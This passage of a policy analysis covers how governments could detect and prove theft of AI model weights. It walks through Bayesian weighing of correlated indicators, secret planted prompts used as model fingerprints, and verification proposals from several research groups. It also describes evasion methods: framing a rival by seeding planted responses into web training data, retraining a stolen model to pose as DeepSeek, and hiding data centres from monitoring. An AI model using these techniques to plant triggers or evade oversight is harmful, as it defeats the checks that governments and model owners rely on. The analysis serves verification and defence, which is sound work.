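Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. With the payoffs Gan chose for his main example, a 32 percent chance of detection within 12 months, or about 3.1 percent a month, is enough at the start of the pause. The required monthly chance rises to 4.4 percent after a year and 5.2 percent after 18 months. The illustrative 5 percent used earlier would therefore deter cheating for the first year but not at month 18. Gan says no evidence guides some of his payoff values, so these thresholds show only how the requirement grows.

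If deterrence fails, the risk is also large, because at Gan's threshold 68 percent of secret programmes would succeed. To limit that share to 20 percent, inspectors would need a monthly detection rate of about 13 percent if they had 12 months, and 24 percent if they had six. The 200-person agency in the earlier example, with its 1.7 percent monthly risk of a leak, would have only about a 10 percent chance of exposure in six months.

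## How strong is the evidence when indicators are combined, and who could act on it?

Investigators of a suspected theft would probably find several weak indicators before a strong one. They would have to judge how strong the weak ones are together, and then decide whether that evidence justifies a private warning, sanctions or a formal accusation.

### Three weak indicators and one strong one

Suppose that a foreign company releases a chatbot, and an analyst puts the odds that it runs on stolen weights at 1 to 20. She has three indicators. The model scores well above the company's trend, which she thinks is three times as probable if the company has stolen weights as if it has not. The chatbot writes like an American model and sometimes gives that model's name, which she gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The company also seems to have too few chips to have trained so good a model, a ratio of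 2. All these figures are invented. Multiplying them gives:

(1 / 20) × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 / 20

The odds are now 24 to 20, or 55 percent, so theft seems more likely than not.

This calculation is valid only if the indicators are independent. That means that once the analyst assumes theft, or assumes no theft, seeing one indicator doesn't make the others any more likely. But "no theft" covers two very different histories. Suppose that her 20 parts against theft consist of 5 for distillation and 15 for independent work. A distiller would be sure to show all three indicators, and so would a thief. A company working alone would make such a jump one time in nine, would seem short of chips one time in three, and would never imitate the American model. Taken one at a time, these assumptions produce the same ratios as before. Without theft, for example, the jump has a probability of (5 × 1 + 15 × 1/9)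 / 20, or one third, so its ratio is 3. Taken together, they produce a much lower figure:

| Indicators counted | Theft | Distillation | Independent work | Probability of theft | Probability from simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Jump in capability | 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| Also the resemblance | 1 | 5 | 0 | 17 percent | 38 percent |
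| Also the shortage of chips | 1 | 5 | 0 | 17 percent | 55 percent |

The joint ratio is 4, not 24. Once the resemblance has ruled out independent work, the shortage of chips adds nothing, because a thief and a distiller would both show it. The analyst can avoid the mistake by asking how probable each new indicator is given the ones she has already counted. In this order the ratios are 3, 4/3 and 1, which multiply to 4.

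The September advisory on distillation and Anthropic's own reports share an origin, so an error there could appear in both, and together they count for less than two independent pieces of evidence.

Now suppose that the American owner sends the chatbot a secret prompt that it planted in a model it never released, and the chatbot gives the planted response. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, this result alone raises the original odds from 1:20 to 50:1, a probability of 98 percent. Adding the other three indicators raises the probability only to 99.5 percent.

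The ratio of 1,000 assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the secret reached the company in some way other than theft of the weights. If the owner learns that a contractor kept the list of secrets on an unprotected laptop and raises that chance to 1 in 50, the ratio drops to 50 and the probability to 71 percent. More matches from the same list would not make up for this, because one leak would explain them all, but a match from a second list held by a different team would greatly strengthen the evidence.

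### What silence shows

Correlation also affects how much the absence of indicators counts as evidence. Suppose that an agency watches five channels for a year: new products, cyber operations, propaganda, state agencies and the suspect's research. If theft would produce a sign in each channel 20 percent of the time, and the channels were independent, the probability of seeing no sign in any of them after a theft would be 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Seeing none would cut the odds of theft to about a third, from 1:20 to about 1:61.

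But thieves differ in how careful they are. Suppose instead that 70 percent of them would leave no sign anywhere, while the careless 30 percent would show up in each channel two times out of three. Each channel still has a 20 percent chance of producing a sign if there has been a theft. But the chance that all five show nothing is now 70 percent, so finding no signs lowers the odds of theft only to about 1 to 29. Nearly all of that reduction comes from ruling out careless thieves, and a sixth channel with no sign would change almost nothing.

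A government under suspicion can't easily prove its innocence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, says that a state can show it has a capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of various kinds. Showing that it doesn't have a stolen model would be especially hard, because the file would fit on a few hard drives and no inspection could cover every drive in a country.

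Refusing an inspection proves little either. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. A government with no stolen weights could refuse to open its intelligence agencies' data centres for the same reason.

### Planted evidence, false trails and interested accusers

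Because a planted response is such convincing evidence, someone might fake one to frame a rival. A government that had stolen an owner's list of secret prompts could post them, with their responses, on web pages that the rival's developers were likely to collect as training text. The rival's model might then give those responses without its developers knowing why. If the analyst, who has so far assumed that nobody is trying to fool her, puts the chance of such a frame-up at 1 in 200, on top of the 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental leak, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 167 and the probability of theft falls from 98 to 89 percent. The owner can guard against this by searching the web for its secrets and by also testing traits that nobody could copy from a web page, such as the model's mistakes on hundreds of obscure questions.

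A thief may also make the evidence point to someone else. This is easiest in cyber operations, where victims see only commands and traffic. A thief who connected a stolen American model to Artex would look much like the many attackers who use Artex with a cheap DeepSeek model. In case investigators found the server, the thief could also retrain the stolen model to call itself DeepSeek and imitate its style. Investigators who already have an ordinary explanation have little reason to look closely, so the deception would not have to survive a careful examination.

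Victims can use deception too. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation-policy think tank, recommends that American agencies work with AI companies to track and mislead industrial spies. One way would be to leave a decoy model, with its own secret responses, where a spy would find it. If those responses later turned up in a foreign product, the owner would have strong evidence and might know which server the file came from. But the accused government could reply that the Americans had arranged the whole thing.

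That reply would have some force because the accuser usually controls the evidence. The owner holds the original model, the watermark key and the list of secrets, so it is best able to fabricate a match. It may also compete directly with the accused, as Ko's start-up did with Upstage in the mistaken Solar Open accusation. The US government has an interest too. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead and cite an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to it.

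An accuser with a stake in the outcome can still be right, but its allegation alone is weaker evidence than the test results it presents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would allege theft in 90 percent of real cases and in 30 percent of cases in which a rival had only distilled its model. The allegation by itself would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of theft. If an outside laboratory reproduced the company's test result, the ratio could be much higher.

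An owner can make its evidence harder to dispute with a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a piece of data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data hasn't changed since the string was made. Harack and colleagues propose commitments as a way for states to prove what their computers have run. An owner could similarly publish a separate commitment for each secret prompt and response on the day it plants them. If it later disclosed one pair, anyone could confirm that the pair was older than the suspect product. This would show that the owner hadn't invented the pair afterward, but not that the pair hadn't leaked or that the suspect hadn't been framed.

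### Probability and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, gives standard phrases for ranges of probability. The analyst's 17 percent would be "very unlikely" (5 to 20 percent), the mistaken 55 percent would be on the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely", and 98 percent would be "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). Analysts rate their confidence separately, by how good and plentiful their sources are and how sound their reasoning is. They may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

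The example shows why they need both. The prior odds of 1 to 20 are a guess, and another analyst might reasonably have started between 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. With the joint ratio of 4, that range of priors gives a probability of theft from 4 to 44 percent. With the planted response, it gives 91 to 99.5 percent. The first judgement deserves low confidence because it depends mostly on the choice of prior, and the second deserves more if the analyst has checked how the owner protected its list of secrets. An official who hears "very unlikely, low confidence" should understand that one more good test could change the answer completely.

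Analysts also use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst makes a table with every plausible explanation along the top and every piece of evidence down the side. She checks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation and discards evidence that fits them all equally. She then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

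In the chatbot case, this procedure would have exposed the error quickly, because all three weak indicators fit distillation as well as theft. She would then look for evidence against one of the two. Finding no trace of the company in the owner's logs would count against distillation, and wrong answers from the chatbot about obscure facts that the original model gets right would count against theft.

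With this method, an analyst who simply counts the items against each explanation may still count correlated items several times. She may also be unable to eliminate an explanation that fits everything, such as a perfectly careful thief or an elaborate frame-up. Such explanations belong in the table, but she has to rely on prior odds to avoid giving them too much weight.

### How much proof each response needs

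An official deciding whether to act has to weigh two mistakes. Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent party and M the harm of doing nothing about a real theft. If the probability of theft is p, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is therefore better when:

p > F / (F + M)

The next table applies this to three responses, with invented harms and prior odds of 1 to 20.

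| Response | F compared with M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Three weak indicators (ratio 4) | Planted response, list possibly leaked (ratio 50) | Planted response, list secure (ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 1 to 9 | 10 percent | 2.2 | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Sanctions | 3 to 1 | 75 percent | 60 | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |
| Finding of treaty breach | 19 to 1 | 95 percent | 380 | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

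A private warning to the owner needs very little proof. The owner can search its logs and check old backups, which may produce better evidence, and if the warning is wrong, it has wasted some effort. An early warning is also more useful, because companies delete logs. A public warning is riskier, since it reveals to the suspect what investigators have noticed.

Sanctions harm the target, but a government can lift them later and can impose them on classified evidence. After the three weak indicators, the analyst is certain that the company either stole the weights or distilled the model, so a government that considered both sanctionable could act without determining which happened. The case for sanctions would then depend on whether distillation deserves them, and Washington and Beijing disagree about that. The United States has acted sparingly. Remler wrote in June that it had taken no action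 against a Chinese AI developer since 2024, when it restricted exports to Zhipu.

A finding that a government has broken a treaty needs the most proof, partly because it could end the treaty and partly because the accuser must persuade other members, who might not share its prior odds. A member that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would put the probability of theft at only 50 percent even after a planted response with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Governments have not insisted on certainty, though. Before the Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", as Harack and colleagues recall. How much proof states demand also depends on what cheating could achieve. States spent decades solving verification before agreeing to ban chemical weapons, yet they accepted a ban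 on biological weapons without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, would put the burden of proof on the suspected government. In its post on covert projects, it imagines leaders telling such a government that they will destroy its means of building superintelligence unless it proves that it is doing no dangerous work. MIRI believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which makes M enormous. If ignoring a real violation were 100 times as bad as punishing an innocent government, the threshold would be about 1 percent. The analyst's prior odds of 1 to 20 are already above that, so on these assumptions she should recommend an attack before she has any evidence. But an attack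 might also start a war between nuclear powers, which makes F enormous too. Because both harms are so large and so uncertain, the formula gives no usable threshold. MIRI's rule would also require an accused government to prove that it doesn't have the stolen weights, which is nearly impossible because the file could be on any hard drive.

Making a case public also reveals any secret prompt used as evidence, so the owner can no longer rely on it against the accused or any other thief who holds the same weights. It also shows them what kind of mark to look for. An owner that had committed to each of 20 secrets separately could reveal three, which were enough in the earlier example, and keep the other 17 hidden. Revealing evidence from spies or intercepted messages does more damage, as the prosecution of Klaus Fuchs showed.

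Harack and colleagues describe a way to check secret material without revealing it. Rival states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, run agreed programs there on each other's data, and see only the results. The researchers designed the centre to check compliance with rules on computation, but it could also compare two sets of weights and report only a similarity score. A guilty government would likely submit a different model. To prevent this, network equipment in that government's data centres would have to record commitments to the weights those centres ran, and inspectors would have to install the equipment before any dispute. The researchers think computations in data centres can't be verified on a large scale today, but could be after a few years of serious effort. Even a complete system would cover only the data centres that a government had declared.

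### What proposed agreements expect of intelligence agencies

Inspectors cannot visit a data centre that they don't know about, so all the main proposals rely on intelligence agencies to some extent. Harack and colleagues would have these agencies check states' declarations. Satellite images and spies make it harder for a state to hide a site or leave activities out of its declarations. But the researchers doubt that intelligence alone could reliably and continuously track everything a rival's data centres compute, so they rely mainly on cooperative checks.

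They also prefer rules about inputs to rules about effects. They argue that an agreement on coal and steel is more stable than one on tanks, and that rules on chips and model creation should likewise last longer than rules on what AI does in the world. By that reasoning, downstream indicators should play only a supporting role. They add that states often cannot tell who is behind a cyber attack, which makes the threat of punishment less credible and helps explain why such attacks are so common. The same would apply to covert use of a stolen model if other states could see only its effects.

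Rules that focus on inputs leave a gap for stolen weights, because the thief has skipped the stage they control most closely. Harack and colleagues refer readers to RAND's study on protecting weights. Their appendix lists a registry of models and a system for attesting to a model's fingerprint, either of which might expose a stolen copy on a declared machine. A copy on undeclared machines would be much harder to find.

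Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examine ten ways to detect two kinds of violation: training a model without permission and building an unauthorised data centre. A state could use five of them without the suspect's consent. The researchers also describe how a cheat might evade each one:

| Method | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|
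| Satellite and infrared images | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the organisation small and secretive |
| Energy monitoring | Hide the data centre's demand, for example inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |

Four of the five look for buildings, power, chips or the money to pay for them. A thief who ran a stolen model in a permitted data centre would have committed neither violation, and only a whistleblower would be likely to know. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and paying them. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. A reward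 on that scale might tempt an engineer who recognised the model he was working on, if he could leave the country to collect it.

The paper compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which cover each other's holes only if the holes are in different places. If each of the five methods independently missed half of all cheats, all five together would miss about 3 percent. But a cheat that spread its chips over many small sites would weaken the satellite, energy and customs methods at once, so the share missed would be higher. Running a stolen model needs fewer chips than training a new one, which makes small sites more practical for a thief than for most other cheats.

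MIRI's post considers two inputs to a covert project, chips and research. Its author is optimistic about finding most chips, but guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring and expects that number to fall as chips wear out. The draft treaty would monitor research by placing auditors inside former AI laboratories, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every power plant. The author also guesses that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI.

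Stealing a finished model would get around much of this. The thief would not need the top 500 researchers to build it, and even the low estimate of hidden chips would probably be enough to run it for a government's own use. The treaty would also let people keep running today's models on monitored chips, so running a stolen copy of one might look like permitted use. A shortage of chips would not stop the thief from trying to improve the copy, either. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

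MIRI also discusses, without endorsing it, a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to show how far a cheat could have got. If the shadow project trained its own models from scratch, it would underestimate the progress of a cheat who started with stolen weights. To be realistic, it would have to start from the best model that a spy could have taken before the treaty came into force.

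IFP's report gives intelligence agencies the largest role. Fist and colleagues think governments might want an agreement before the technology to verify it is ready, since by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. In that case, they write, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the work of certifying that the other side was complying. They propose that agencies track foreign computing power as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

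The same report makes the most direct proposal on stolen weights, in a footnote. Competing teams would receive small clusters of chips and make mock agreements, with prizes both for cheating undetected and for proving that another team cheated. One sample agreement forbids running a particular set of weights, or small variations on it. A contest under that agreement would show how well inspectors could find a known stolen model on machines they were allowed to monitor, and how much a cheater would have to change the model to evade them.

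### Advice to Washington on watching foreign models

Researchers at IFP and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have urged the US government to learn about Chinese models sooner. Fist (2025) told a House committee in April 2025 that DeepSeek had surprised Washington even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He asked for a government team that could predict the capabilities of unreleased models from their code, published research or indirect signals, using information from intelligence agencies and American developers. He wanted people who had worked on the largest models. Many of them are in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

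By August 2026 IFP's advice had become more detailed. Fist and colleagues recommend that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI gather intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, and the laboratories' computer systems and suppliers. They would put the people who run spies, intercept messages and catch foreign agents in one organisation, and give analysts of Chinese technology access to the raw reports. The organisation would warn senior officials when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk or when Beijing was ignoring its commitments. The three agencies would also help American AI companies catch spies.

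For a suspected theft, the most useful part of this plan is probably bringing those people together, which the CIA's bomb analysts lacked in the late 1940s. An analyst who knew both that a Chinese laboratory had improved suddenly and that an American company had found an intruder on its servers could use each fact to interpret the other. Because the two facts come from different sources, they would also be nearly independent evidence.

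The plan would make leaks more likely by giving more analysts raw intelligence, and one leak could expose an informant inside a laboratory who was the best source on what it was running. The agencies would also act as investigator, accuser and, under an early agreement, judge of compliance. Other governments might not trust a verdict from agencies whose own government was trying to stay ahead. Fist and colleagues concede that American involvement might similarly reduce foreign confidence in verification technology, but they consider speed more important than international support.

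They also recommend preventing theft. They judge that well-resourced states can steal weights today and that AI companies cannot stop them. They want the government to write guidelines for RAND's security levels 4 and 5 and to build a trial data centre that meets them. They cite RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale version. Better security would also make later investigations easier by lowering the prior odds of theft and leaving fewer people who could have leaked a secret.

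Remler, at CNAS, relies more on testing than on spying. He wants the Department of Commerce to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and give officials any classified findings within 96 hours. National laboratories would test how Chinese models perform at military planning, cyber attacks and weapons design, and a new centre would let American developers share what they know about threats. One of the centre's first jobs would be to develop signatures of AI-driven hacking and work out which models hackers prefer. That would help investigators judge whether an ordinary model could explain an attack.

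Remler argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, regardless of the gap with American ones. This makes sense for defence, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its owner built it or stole it. An investigator of theft also needs to measure the gap, to tell whether a jump in capability is unusual. Three days is enough for benchmarks, but to test whether a model descends from an American one, the American model's owner would have to prepare questions in advance. Remler acknowledges that secrecy limits who can act on classified results, and asks the laboratories to produce summaries that the government can publish.

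He also proposes monthly meetings with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, to agree on common tests, coordinate the release of findings and take joint action. He would dissolve the group if it produced nothing measurable in its first year. In a theft case, members could repeat the owner's tests before anyone made an accusation, which would partly answer the objection that the accuser had checked its own evidence. But he deliberately leaves out countries that hedge between Washington and Beijing, the governments an American accusation would most need to persuade.
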